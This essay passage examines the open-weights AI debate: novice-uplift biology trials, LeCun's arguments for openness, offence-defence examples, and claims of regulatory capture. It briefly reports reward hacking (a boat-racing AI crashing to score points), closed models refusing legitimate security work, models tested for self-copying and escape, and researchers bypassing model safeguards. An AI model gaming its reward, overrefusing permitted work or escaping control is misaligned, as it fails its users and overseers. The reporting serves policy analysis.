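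Two much more thorough trials appeared in February 2026, and at first sight they disagree. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, reported a large effect. Their 57 novices worked on eight sets of difficult biology problems at a computer, for up to 13 hours on the longest. Those who could use language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. On three of the four sets where a comparison was possible, they also did better than experts who had only the internet. (The experts had just 15 to 30 minutes per question, which flatters the novices.)

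The models often scored higher by themselves than the novices using them did, so the novices were not getting the most out of them. Despite the safeguards, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in obtaining sensitive information. This supports both sides of the argument about open weights. It suggests that the models were a real help to novices, but also that the safeguards on closed models were weak in mid-2025, in which case releasing an open model adds less risk.

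The other trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), took place in a real laboratory. Over eight weeks, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience worked on five tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, without being taught how. The researchers randomly assigned about half of them to use only the internet, and gave the rest the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as well, with the safety filters switched off.

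Only 4 of the 77 people with models completed the three central tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). The models did seem to help with parts of the work. In growing cells, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, and those with models succeeded about six days sooner. More of them also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, and a figure below 1 would mean that the models reduced success.

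The trial illustrates the problem of small numbers better than RAND's does. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, but the work was far harder than they expected. They later calculated that a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of completing the central tasks, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to roughly 12%. The results still make a very large effect on novices unlikely.

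The two results can both be right, because answering questions about biology is different from doing laboratory work. People in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, presumably because videos show how to carry out the physical steps. Novices also find it hard to notice when a model is wrong, and the models often gave wrong answers for the task that depended most on exact genetic sequences. According to Hong and colleagues, the International AI Safety Report 2026, which Bengio led, also said that little research had examined whether high scores on biology tests translate into help in the laboratory.

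People who already have laboratory skills may gain more from a model than novices do. Gopal and colleagues cited an estimate that up to 30,000 researchers could assemble an influenza virus. The 2026 trials provide little evidence about how much a model would help such researchers.

| Study | Participants | What the researchers compared | Safeguards on the models | Laboratory work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
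| Soice and colleagues | 3 groups | Nothing | On for some | No |
| Gopal and colleagues | 17 people | Llama 2 with and without refusals | On in one version, off in the other | No |
| Mouton and colleagues | 12 main teams | Internet, with and without a model | On | No |
| OpenAI | 100 people | Internet, with and without GPT-4 | On for students, off for experts | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 people | Internet, with and without models | On | No |
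| Hong and colleagues | 153 people | Internet, with and without models | Filters off | Yes |

None of the six compared people using the internet with people using a well-protected closed model and people using an altered open model. That comparison would measure the marginal risk of releasing weights. Without it, the best anyone can do is test closed models and assume that open ones will soon be as good.

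In 2026, the British AI Security Institute estimated that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones. The gap varies by skill and may be wider in biology than in programming if developers filter their training data, but the estimate gives a rough idea of the length of NTIA's runway. The laboratory trial ended on 22 August 2025, and Hong and colleagues published their results almost six months later, on 18 February 2026. By then, on that estimate, people could probably download models about as capable as the ones in the trial.

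## LeCun's case for open models

Even a release that adds very little risk needs some benefit to justify it. LeCun made three independent claims about the benefits of open models: they would stop a few companies from controlling what everyone reads, outsiders would find and repair their faults, and faster progress would keep well-meaning users ahead of criminals.

He made all three claims to the US Senate's intelligence committee on 19 September 2023. Benjamin Jensen, a specialist in military strategy, and Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who studies Chinese technology, testified with him. The transcript, in the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Advancing Intelligence in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), records some objections that LeCun had to answer on the spot.

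### In the Senate and on social media

LeCun's written statement was conciliatory. He wrote that his argument did not mean "every model can or should be open sourced". He praised the voluntary safety commitments leading companies had made to the White House and asked governments to agree on common standards for transparency and testing. On X that autumn he was much harsher, calling Tegmark's scenarios "preposterous" and warning of fearmongering campaigns. In a post in the Hugging Face collection, he wrote that enthusiasm for the first LLaMA had convinced Meta's leaders that the benefits of releasing Llama 2 "would overwhelmingly outweigh the risks".

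The change was mostly in tone. LeCun told Senator Jerry Moran that he expected companies such as Meta to publish common platforms and other businesses to build commercial products on them, and that those products need not be open. So his remark that some models should stay closed seems to be about products. He did not name any ability that would make a basic model too dangerous to publish. When Senator Jon Ossoff asked what he was proposing, LeCun said that openness should "certainly not be mandated", but should not be "regulated out of existence" either. This fits what he wrote on X about regulating products and leaving research alone.

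He told the senators in writing that open release would help America stay ahead of its adversaries, so that the most important models "are developed here and represent and share our values". He rarely stressed this reason elsewhere, and it is in tension with his argument that no single country or company should decide what values an assistant has.

### The information diet

LeCun's political argument has four steps:

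1. People will soon get nearly all their information through AI assistants, which will replace search engines.
2. Whoever trains an assistant influences its answers, and no assistant is free of bias.
3. No single company can represent all the world's languages, cultures and opinions.
4. People everywhere will help to train a shared model only if it is open.

He concluded that the models underneath these assistants must be open. "That cannot be proprietary; it's too dangerous," he told Ossoff. He told TIME that a company on the American West Coast could not produce Wikipedia. He said people needed a variety of assistants "for the same reason we need a diverse press".

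The worry about control is reasonable. Howard pointed out that a company with a secret model that everybody relies on "can shape what people believe", and could censor whatever it liked. A small example came in 2026 when, according to Konwinski's *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Anthropic adopted a policy that could silently worsen its model's answers if users seemed to be training a competing system. The company reversed the policy after researchers objected. Konwinski complained that Anthropic had assumed the decision was its own to make. The policy would not have affected somebody running a downloaded model.

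The comparison with Wikipedia is weaker. Volunteers write and correct a single Wikipedia that everyone reads. Meta chose Llama 2's training data and trained the model itself, and outsiders could change only their own copies. LeCun partly acknowledged this when he told TIME that people around the world would have to train such systems "or at least" fine-tune them. Fine-tuning can teach a model a dialect or a political outlook, but it adds little to what the model learned from trillions of words that someone else selected.

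LeCun later backed a project that is much closer to Wikipedia. He described it, Project Tapestry, in a speech at the United Nations, which Belshaw (2026) transcribed in *On the importance of Open Source AI*. Institutions in many countries would train one model together. Each would train on its own data, keep that data local, and send the others only the resulting changes to the weights. LeCun said he had tried to interest Meta's leadership in the idea, "but that didn't quite fly".

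The press is diverse because it has many owners, though most newspapers are privately owned and don't let rivals copy their work. The comparison with the press therefore supports having many competing assistants, whether open or closed. Open weights are still an important way to get them, because a university or a small country that can't pay to train a large model can adapt an open one.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes, for example, a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and a Swiss public consortium that published a national model along with its data and code. But models like these would fall below the threshold that Bengio proposed, so he could support them all.

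LeCun's political argument requires the strongest models to be open as well because, as he said in his UN speech, "people will just use the best system that's around". If he is right, a modest Swiss model won't protect anyone from an information monopoly. Here his argument conflicts with Bengio's threshold, because the benefit LeCun cared about most comes from the same models that might be dangerous.

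Open release also hasn't spread influence very widely so far. In *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) lists the most important open-weight models by date. Nine of the ten from January 2025 to August 2026 came from Chinese laboratories. Jensen had told the senators that Chinese rules require training data to adhere to socialist thought. People elsewhere can try to correct a Chinese model's bias by fine-tuning it, which they can't do with a closed American one, but they have to notice the bias first.

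### Safety through scrutiny

LeCun cited the software behind the internet as evidence that openness makes technology safer. Most websites run on open programs such as Linux, an operating system, and Apache, which sends web pages to readers. He told Mark Warner, the committee's chairman, that internet infrastructure was commercial at first, and that the open versions won partly because they were more secure.

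Programmers can find a mistake in ordinary software by reading the code, then send a correction to the maintainers, who publish a new version. A language model's weights, however, are billions of numbers, and nobody can find a fault by reading them. Outsiders can provoke bad behaviour and study what happens inside the model, but a lasting repair usually requires more training.

LeCun described to Senator Martin Heinrich how Meta had tested Llama 2. A separate team spent thousands of hours trying to make it produce dangerous content, and the company gave limited access to friendly hackers at DEF CON, a security conference. After the release, Meta offered rewards to people who reported weaknesses, and LeCun said the feedback was constant. This shows that outsiders were useful, but the hackers at DEF CON tested the model without Meta publishing its weights.

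Ding thought that open release suited basic architecture, such as internet protocols, but he was "less convinced" that it was the best way to reduce harm from specific, powerful models. He suggested that companies could instead let outside researchers examine those models under controlled conditions. He cited a proposal by Toby Shevlane, a former colleague, for laboratories to share copies saved at earlier stages of training. Researchers could then watch abilities and behaviour develop, which they can't do with only the published final weights.

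Public access has still been very valuable for research. Lermen and colleagues could measure how little it costs to remove a model's safeguards only because Meta had released Llama 2, so some of the best evidence against open weights came from research that depended on them. Bengio pointed out that open access also helps attackers, because it makes finding a way around a model's safeguards much easier.

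Outsiders can test closed models to some extent through the service customers use. The non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of ways to make xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro ignore their safeguards, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. But the company decides how much they can see. The public knows that Claude models broke into real systems during Anthropic's security tests mainly because Anthropic disclosed it.

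Someone also has to examine open code to find its bugs. Programmers around the world had been free to read the code of Firefox, Mozilla's open-source browser, during the 20 years that one bug remained in it. Mozilla found the bug in 2026 with the help of Claude Mythos, a closed model, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*.

### "My good AI against your bad AI"

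LeCun's remaining argument was about speed. He told TIME that society could either try to keep the technology secret and hope that criminals didn't get it, or open it up as widely as possible so that progress is fast and "the bad guys always trail behind". He preferred the second strategy, in which it would be "my good AI against your bad AI".

He had joked to the senators about a good guy with AI beating a bad guy with AI, but he seriously expected this because he thought good people were far more numerous, better educated and better funded. His example was social media, where AI had greatly improved the removal of terrorist propaganda over five years. That success came in an unusually favourable case for the defender, because Meta owns the network on which the propaganda appears and can delete it, while no one has such control over the world's computers, let alone the air people breathe.

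In an interview for TIME, Billy Perrigo asked LeCun what would happen if a person who wanted to dominate others gave an AI that goal. LeCun said that "smarter, good AIs" would take it down, as police and armies deal with violent people. Perrigo objected that police and armies "have a monopoly on the use of force", which they would lose if everyone had the same AI. LeCun answered that Americans can buy guns anywhere, and that many people own extremely powerful weapons although the police have a legal monopoly on force. "And that's going well?" Perrigo asked. LeCun said he considered guns a much bigger danger to Americans than AI. Perrigo said afterwards that he was agnostic about existential risk, but thought an AI could be dangerous without being superintelligent.

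LeCun's answer damaged his case, because he defended the wide distribution of one powerful tool by pointing to another that he thought was killing people. The word "smarter" is also a problem, because if everybody can download the best model, the police can't have a smarter one than the criminals. The police can run more copies of it on more computers, which may be enough in a contest that depends on effort. But for the police to have a better model, somebody must keep it from the public.

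Bengio replied to the argument in 2024. He first objected that a well-meaning owner doesn't guarantee a well-behaved AI, because the system may pursue its goal in ways the owner never wanted. Counting good owners therefore overestimates the number of good AIs. Ding had told the senators about programmers who trained an AI to race a boat but specified its reward badly. The AI learned that the quickest way to score points was to crash, though Ding said everyone involved had been trying to do the right thing.

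Bengio also doubted that a majority of good AIs would defeat a few bad ones. Numbers help in a direct fight, but an attacker can choose a method that is hard to defend against. His main example was biological weapons, which someone can develop in secret and release all at once while the defenders are still looking for a cure. He thought countries rarely used them in war because a disease can spread back to the attacker's own people. That risk would not deter an AI that wanted to eliminate humanity, but it would deter most human attackers, so this part of his argument applies much better to an AI out of control than to terrorism.

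### A browser flaw and a virus

The offence-defence balance is whether a technology helps attackers or defenders more when everyone has it. The same model can have a different balance depending on what attackers use it for.

Suppose a developer publishes a model that is excellent at finding software flaws. A browser company and a criminal gang download it on the same day, and both find the same serious flaw within hours. The gang has a working attack by day 10. The company writes a fix by day 5, but users have to wait for the next release. For the Firefox flaws in Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, the median wait was 19 days, so the fix reaches users on day 24. A hospital with old computers takes another 90 days to install it. (All the figures except the 19 days are invented.)

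The last column assumes that the company had the model 93 days before the gang did.

| Who is using the browser | Day the fix is installed | Days open to attack | Days open to attack with the head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| People whose browser updates itself | 24 | 14 | 0 |
| The hospital | 114 | 104 | 11 |

Once users have the fix, the gang's copy of the model is useless against that flaw. The company can also run the model on every new version before publishing it. Attackers used to have an advantage because a patient expert could find flaws that automatic tools missed, and an attacker needed only one flaw. Writing for Mozilla, Holley (2026) argued in *The zero-days are numbered* that defenders gain the most when machines can find whatever an expert can, because they can then look for all the flaws and remove them.

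Mozilla had some evidence for this. In April 2026, after getting access to Claude Mythos, it fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months. But Mozilla had early access to a closed model, so its success supports giving defenders a head start at least as much as it supports giving the model to everyone.

Suppose the model is just as good at biology, and that a vaccine laboratory and a terrorist group both download it. The group makes a virus and infects ten people. The number infected doubles every five days, so after *t* days it is 10 × 2^(*t*/5). Somebody first has to notice the outbreak. Once the laboratory has a sample, it can design a vaccine in an afternoon, but people still have to test the vaccine, manufacture it and give it to the public.

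| Day the vaccine reaches the public | People infected by then |
|---|---|
| 60 | about 41,000 |
| 80 | about 655,000 |
| 100 | about 10.5 million |

These figures are also invented, and real outbreaks slow down as people stay at home or become immune. They do support LeCun's point that speed is valuable to defenders, since saving 20 days reduces infections sixteenfold. But the model mainly speeds up the design of the vaccine, while trials, factories and clinics cause most of the delay. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers overnight, and a computer that gets it in time works as well as before, but a vaccine comes too late for anyone already infected.

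The attackers have practical difficulties too. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, novices with the best models were no more likely to complete the central steps of making a virus than novices without them. But attackers need to succeed only once and can choose when and where, whereas defenders have to protect billions of people. Many of the most useful defences, such as checking orders for synthetic DNA or watching for outbreaks, have to be in place before the attack. So LeCun's argument is fairly convincing for software that people update quickly, less so for hospitals and old machines, and weak for a contagious virus.

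### Using the closed models' lead

By 2026 many people on both sides accepted that open models would eventually do whatever closed ones could. They now argued about whether the delay was long enough to be useful. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) put the best open model 93 days behind on 3 December. Barry found a longer gap in hacking, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

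*Open Questions On Open Weights*, an August 2026 essay on Astral Codex Ten, is by a writer who worries about AI takeover but is relaxed about open models. This is because, if the leading closed models are under control, they will have about six months to warn people and prepare before an equally capable open model appears. The writer also expects governments to act after the first serious incident. The essay argues that AI will make bioterrorism twice as effective before making it a thousand times more effective, and that an attack that kills two people instead of one would be enough to frighten politicians into a ban.

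That last argument depends on a small attack happening first. The essay concedes that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so quick, that AI might go from enabling mild attacks to enabling catastrophic ones before anyone attempts one. A ban also wouldn't recall the weights that people had already downloaded. The argument is stronger for hacking, because attacks happen every day and officials would see the damage grow.

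Defenders also need access to the leading model during the delay. Anthropic gave Mozilla access, but a volunteer who maintains a small, widely used program may have to wait. A closed model may also refuse legitimate security work because it resembles an attack. Open models help defenders who face these problems. The Next Web reported that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open model from China, to help defend itself during a breach in 2026. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said that systems that stop one attack could fend off millions more, which a critic in the same article called overstated.

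The most direct test of LeCun's case has been GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026. Z.ai presented it as a gift to defenders and said its models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The article also mentions that attackers had used open-source AI agents against Taiwan's government. In September, Anthropic argued that GLM-5.3 created a major risk of cyberattacks because anyone could download and modify it, according to a *Media Monitor* (2026) summary of an MIT Technology Review article.

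Nathan Lambert, who supports open models, at first thought such warnings were exaggerated. More than a month after the weights came out, he saw little sign of disaster and wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Claude Mythos had been open from the start. A rush of critical flaws in widely used software followed, which people called "Black October", and reported hacks increased. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his view but admitted "I'm nervous about it". He now thought "fine" understated the expense and hard work ahead. He also described how researchers at Epoch AI had used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from any Firefox user who visited it. A real attacker would still have to get people to visit the page, so finding the flaw was only one of several steps.

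It's too early to say who was right about hacking. The flood of newly discovered flaws is consistent with defenders catching up, but also with the start of a bad period for everyone who updates their software slowly. Lambert doesn't show how many of the autumn's attacks involved open models.

The head start is a problem for LeCun in any case, since it exists only because the companies with the strongest models don't publish them. If they all followed his advice and released everything as openly as possible, attackers and defenders would get each new model on the same day, and both rows of the browser table would return to the longer figures.

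### Sharing power without sharing weights

Bengio agreed that a few companies might become far too powerful, but he doubted that open weights would prevent it. Training the most advanced models was becoming so expensive that very few organisations could do it, which gave them "immense power" whether or not they published the results. Other people with the expertise could fine-tune a released model, but they could not train the next one, so they would depend on the same companies to keep giving models away.

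He preferred to put the companies themselves under wider control. The government could require their boards to include members of civil society, independent scientists and representatives of other countries. The companies would have to disclose what their models could do, but not how to build them. Regulators that lacked expertise could rely on non-profits competing to design better safety tests. The law could set out general principles, as it does for aviation, so that officials could adapt as the technology changed.

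This would address some harms that open weights don't, because a board could stop a company from training a dangerous model. But it works only if the overseers are competent and independent. Howard feared that any body with the power to license advanced AI would become perhaps the most powerful group in the world, and an obvious target for the companies it regulated. There is some recent evidence for his concern. Warner reminded the witnesses that Congress had "done nothing" about social media, although the companies had said they were willing to accept rules. OpenAI's board, which was supposed to put the company's mission before profit, dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but he returned within days.

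Someone with a copy of an open-weight model can go on using it even if the company, its board and the government all turn against them, an advantage that Bengio's plan doesn't offer. The Astral Codex Ten essay compares this with the difference between "free yeomen" and "corporate serfs". According to *Media Monitor*, Elizabeth Seger, who led the 2023 paper in favour of withholding some models, told MIT Technology Review that the clearest argument for open ones was to prevent a mass concentration of power.

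In July 2026 a group of technology companies made the same case in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that more than 270 organisations had signed by early August. They wrote that relying on a few closed models leaves society with a few points of failure, and that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. They also admitted that a developer loses control of weights after release. The letter contains no data on these points, and many of its signatories sell products that benefit from free models. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) noted that Google and OpenAI joined even though most of their models are closed.

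Konwinski took a middle position. He took the dangers of cyberattacks and biological weapons seriously and did not want "openness at all costs". He proposed a research commons, a large institution funded by public and charitable money where scientists could work on the most advanced models without joining a private company. Bengio had recommended similar publicly funded laboratories to the Senate in 2023, but Konwinski wanted the work to happen in the open. He accepted that the commons could not match the budgets of the largest companies, which he estimated spend billions of dollars on a new model. LeCun's hope that the best models will be open depends on someone paying those costs and then releasing the model openly.

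## The charge of regulatory capture

LeCun warned that a few companies might come to control AI, and he accused three of their leaders of using safety rules to bring this about. He called this use of safety rules regulatory capture, a term from economics. He thought Hinton and Bengio were helping the three leaders without meaning to.

### Where the idea comes from

George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, published the classic account of regulatory capture in 1971. He argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation, which then works mainly for the industry's benefit. Many people had assumed that governments regulate industries to protect the public. The paper never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, but people have associated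 Stigler with the phrase ever since.

Stigler argued that a powerful industry would seek rules rather than money because new firms would enter to share a subsidy, whereas a rule that keeps them out leaves the profits with existing firms. He noted that the American Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

Firms also want governments to hold back rival products and encourage products that people buy alongside theirs. In Stigler's example, butter producers would like less margarine and more bread. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana let trucks carry only 7,000 pounds if they served two or more railway stations and so competed with trains, but 14,000 pounds if they served only one.

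He allowed for exceptions, such as heavy taxes on whiskey, and noticed that politics can favour small firms. When the American government shared out rights to import oil, the smallest refineries got 11.4% of their daily needs and the largest 3.8%. An anniversary essay on ProMarket nevertheless lists overclaiming first among five core weaknesses in his article.

A company can profit from regulation without having plotted to get it, so it helps to separate three situations:

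- Capture by design: a company seeks a rule because the rule will hurt its rivals.
- Accidental advantage: officials write a rule to protect the public, and large companies find it easier to obey than small ones do.
- A convenient warning: somebody sincerely warns of a danger, and a company benefits from the response.

Regulation often gives established firms an advantage by accident. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) cites the economist Sam Peltzman's example of American drug approval, which may well do more good than harm even though established firms can afford the tests far more easily than small innovators. Capture can also happen without bribery, when lawmakers who don't understand a technology ask for help from people who do. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) notes that in AI those people mostly work for the dominant companies.

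LeCun accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of "attempting" regulatory capture, which implies intent. But he granted that some of them were sincere. He told the Financial Times that October that it was "incredibly arrogant" of them to believe only they could be trusted with AI, according to The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown*. Someone who believes this may seek rules that exclude others without thinking about profit.

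LeCun accepted that Hinton and Bengio were honest and accused them only of giving a convenient warning, so their honesty does not rebut his charge.

### What the companies asked for

LeCun never set out the whole accusation in one place, but his posts and interviews add up to this:

1. The leading developers of closed models asked governments for rules.
2. Those rules would burden open release or ban it.
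3. Few competitors would remain, so a handful of companies would control AI.
4. Frightened scientists gave politicians a reason to agree.

The best evidence for the opening step is Altman's appearance before a Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023. Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses what rules they would make. Altman wanted a new agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and revoke the licences of developers who broke the rules (Tech Policy Press, *Transcript*). He also wanted audits by independent experts and tests that a model must pass before release, such as whether it could copy itself and escape. He said that only a few companies could afford to train the most advanced models, so there should be "incredible scrutiny on us and our competitors" (GeekWire, *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls for incredible scrutiny of major AI tech companies*).

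Altman told Kennedy that he owned no shares in OpenAI. That removes the most obvious financial motive, though an executive can want his company to succeed for other reasons.

OpenAI had asked for less regulation while the European Union was writing its AI Act. Early drafts suggested treating general-purpose systems as "high risk", which would have brought strict duties on transparency and human oversight. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, published documents he had obtained through freedom of information requests. OpenAI staff met European officials in June 2022 and in September sent them a seven-page paper arguing that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system by itself. They also opposed an amendment that would have covered systems whose text or images could pass for human work.

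The text that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 contained neither provision. It gave developers of foundation models (large models that others can build on) a shorter list of duties, such as assessing risks and preventing illegal content. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign group. OpenAI replied that it had described its safety practices at officials' request and still supported the EU's aims. In May, while touring capitals to call for global regulation, Altman had said that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the Act. He later took this back.

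This is good evidence that OpenAI influenced a law in its own favour, but not in the way LeCun described. He said the companies were exaggerating danger to get strict rules, whereas in Brussels OpenAI played down the danger to get lenient ones. Its success also helped other developers of general-purpose models, including those that published their weights. Microsoft and Google had lobbied for much the same thing, arguing that the strictest duties should fall on whoever puts a model to a risky use. As Perrigo points out, those businesses are often smaller than the ones that build the models. The big developers may therefore have shifted a burden onto smaller companies, but these were their customers rather than their rivals.

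Altman's two positions were compatible. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that he wanted licences for systems approaching general intelligence, not because of what existing models could do. But asking for strict rules on future models put no burden on OpenAI at the time, while the lighter European duties applied to products it was selling.

If he had been waiting for models to become dangerous enough, his request should have grown more urgent as they improved. When he returned to the Senate in May 2025 he asked instead for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down". Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could 'slow down' U.S.*, noted that he hardly mentioned safety, which had come up dozens of times in 2023. The senators now cared mostly about competition with China. He seems to have followed the political mood, which is not what one would expect from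 a company with a fixed plan to shut out its rivals through licensing. (OpenAI had also opposed SB 1047, California's attempt to impose safety duties, in 2024.)

Specialists in AI policy have mostly worried about weak regulation. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 of them about capture in the United States. The experts were mainly concerned that companies' influence would lead to no rules, weak rules, or rules that favoured some goals over others. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, which means influencing what politicians discuss. Interviews can show only what informed people believe, but these experts' idea of capture was much broader than LeCun's. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator, likewise observes that big technology firms have often exploited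 existing rules rather than trying to create new barriers.

### Licences and open models

The claim that the rules would hurt open release is partly right. Altman told Senator Jon Ossoff that no new law should stop "smaller companies, open source models, researchers" working at a smaller scale. He suggested that the rules cover only models above a certain amount of computation or, preferably, those with dangerous abilities such as helping to create new biological agents. Developers could have kept publishing the weights of other models. Llama 2 would very probably have been exempt, so LeCun exaggerated if he meant that such a law would abolish open-source AI.

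Above the licensing threshold, Altman's plan would have been much harder on an open model than on an equally capable closed one. If the agency withdrew a licence, the company would switch off a closed model, but nobody could switch off every copy of an open one. Gary Marcus, who was also testifying, wanted an agency with "authority to call things back", but the developer of an open model could not carry out such a recall. A law along these lines could rule out open weights for the most capable models without mentioning them. Bengio openly wanted this result, while Altman presented his proposal as friendly to open source.

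The effect on competition depends on the details. Suppose that getting a licence costs any developer $10 million in tests, lawyers and staff, and that the law may exempt models that cost less than $100 million to train. (These figures are invented.)

| Developer | Cost of training the model | Licence cost as a share, no exemption | Licence cost as a share, with the exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market leader | $1 billion | 1% | 1% |
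| Challenger | $150 million | 7% | 7% |
| Start-up | $5 million | 200% | 0% |

The exemption protects the start-up, but the leader has little to fear from a $5 million model. The challenger that might take the leader's customers still pays seven times as much in proportion. *The Open-Source AI Debate Pits Tech Leaders Against Each Other*, from the Spanish business school IESE, similarly argues that licensing favours incumbents whether or not their worries are justified, which makes it hard to distinguish from a plan to increase their profits.

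The proposal's effect on small firms is a good reason to suspect it but not enough to reject it. Drug approval has the same effect, and few people want to buy untested medicines. The force of the capture charge depends on the size of the risk. Someone who thinks that a model could help start a pandemic will accept a less competitive market to prevent one, but someone who agrees with LeCun about the danger will not.

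The prediction that few competitors would remain was never properly tested, because Congress didn't create the agency. Biden's order only required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation* (November 2023) described the government as regulating the industry gently and on its own terms. At the British summit that week, most of the large American developers signed a non-binding agreement to let governments test their models before release. Meta signed, as did OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The number of companies able to train the strongest models has stayed small anyway, mainly because of the cost.

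The scientists' warnings probably made politicians more willing to listen. Hinton and Bengio gave the extinction statement an authority that Altman, who also signed it, could not have given it alone. But most of the European documents predate those warnings, and they show a company trying to reassure officials. The Senate hearing took place two weeks before the statement appeared, and Altman could describe alarming scenarios without the scientists' help. LeCun may have been right that lobbyists used Hinton's or Bengio's words to get rules against open models, but he offered no example that readers could check.

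### What the accused replied

According to NBC Chicago, when Hassabis denied the charge, he divided the risks into three kinds: immediate harms such as deepfakes and bias, misuse by people with bad intentions, and very advanced systems escaping control.

Hassabis's company was advising the British government closely before the summit, so he had the kind of influence that LeCun objected to. A denial is weak evidence, because an executive who was guilty of the charge would also deny it. But Bengio had the same worries about misuse and loss of control, and Hassabis may have held them for the same reasons.

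Hinton had a better defence, because he had left Google and had no company to protect. Bengio was a professor whose proposals would have constrained the companies that LeCun said he was helping. He wanted public laboratories to compete with them and outsiders to sit on their boards. If politicians had adopted his whole plan, OpenAI would have gained a barrier against some rivals but lost much of its independence. However, they might have adopted only the licences, which would have given OpenAI the barrier and left its independence largely intact.

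The fear of losing control of AI is also much older than the companies. Alan Turing said in a 1951 lecture that people should expect machines to take control at some stage, and the statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 about machines designing ever better machines. OpenAI was founded in 2015, so nobody can have invented the fear to protect its business. The fear's age doesn't make it correct, and companies could still have made use of it later.

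LeCun's charge also has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous, since a company can have a reason to exaggerate a risk that is real. Motive matters more when outsiders have to take a company's word for something, such as an unpublished test of whether its model can help make a weapon. Hinton and Bengio mostly relied on arguments that anyone could examine. LeCun examined them at length and could have disagreed with them without making the accusation.

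### The same test for Meta

Meta had as much to gain from its position as OpenAI had from licences. IESE's article pointed out that training is expensive and that a company which gives its models away must find the money elsewhere, which Meta did through advertising. In *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (July 2024), Zuckerberg wrote that "selling access to AI models isn't our business model", so releasing them did not threaten Meta's income as it would a closed developer's. He also complained about Apple's limits on Meta's apps and did not want to depend on another company's closed technology again.

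Stigler's example of butter producers, who benefit from cheap bread, helps to explain this. Meta sells advertisements beside posts, pictures and conversations, and cheap AI helps people make more of that content. Language models complement Meta's business as bread complements butter, but they are the main product OpenAI sells. A free model from Meta also holds down the price OpenAI can charge. Meta would therefore have had good commercial reasons to oppose limits on open weights even if LeCun had never worked there.

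Meta's Llama 2 licence limited use by very large companies and the training of competing models, which protected Meta in a similar way to the rules it opposed. But a competitor could avoid these contractual limits by choosing another model, which is easier than avoiding a law.

In December 2023 Meta also launched the AI Alliance with IBM and more than 50 other members, including the chip makers AMD and Intel, Hugging Face, and a number of universities. The members promised to work together on open models and tools and to inform policymakers. IBM already disagreed with OpenAI about regulation. At the May hearing IBM's representative, Christina Montgomery, had said that no new agency was needed and that the government should regulate particular uses of AI, not the technology itself. Her position was close to LeCun's distinction between products and research. The Star's *AI's future could be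 'open-source' or closed*, published in December, reported that technology leaders on all sides were lobbying hard for rules that favoured them.

Companies can influence policy through research too. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) examined an article by 17 experts that urged governments to base AI policy on scientific evidence. Five of the experts, including Meta's vice-president of AI research, had company ties that the article didn't disclose. The recommendation may still be sensible, but waiting for more evidence usually means keeping current policy for now, which suited Meta, so readers should have been told about the ties.

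Meta's interests later changed. In a July 2025 letter about "personal superintelligence", Zuckerberg wrote that the company would need to be "careful about what we choose to open source". By then Meta was spending heavily to recruit researchers and catch up with the leading laboratories. In April 2026 it released a new flagship model, Muse Spark, without its weights, though it hoped to open later versions.

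A cynical reading is that Meta gave models away while it was behind and stopped when it had something worth selling. However, Zuckerberg had said in 2023 that superintelligence would make the company reconsider, so he could also claim to be keeping his word. Both explanations predict the same behaviour. Either way, Meta's retreat undermines any plan that depends on a large company continuing to publish its best work, because the company can stop at any time.

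None of this refutes LeCun. He cared about open research before he joined Meta and kept defending it after he left. Anyone who dismisses Hinton and Bengio because their warnings were useful to OpenAI would have to dismiss LeCun too, since his were useful to Meta.

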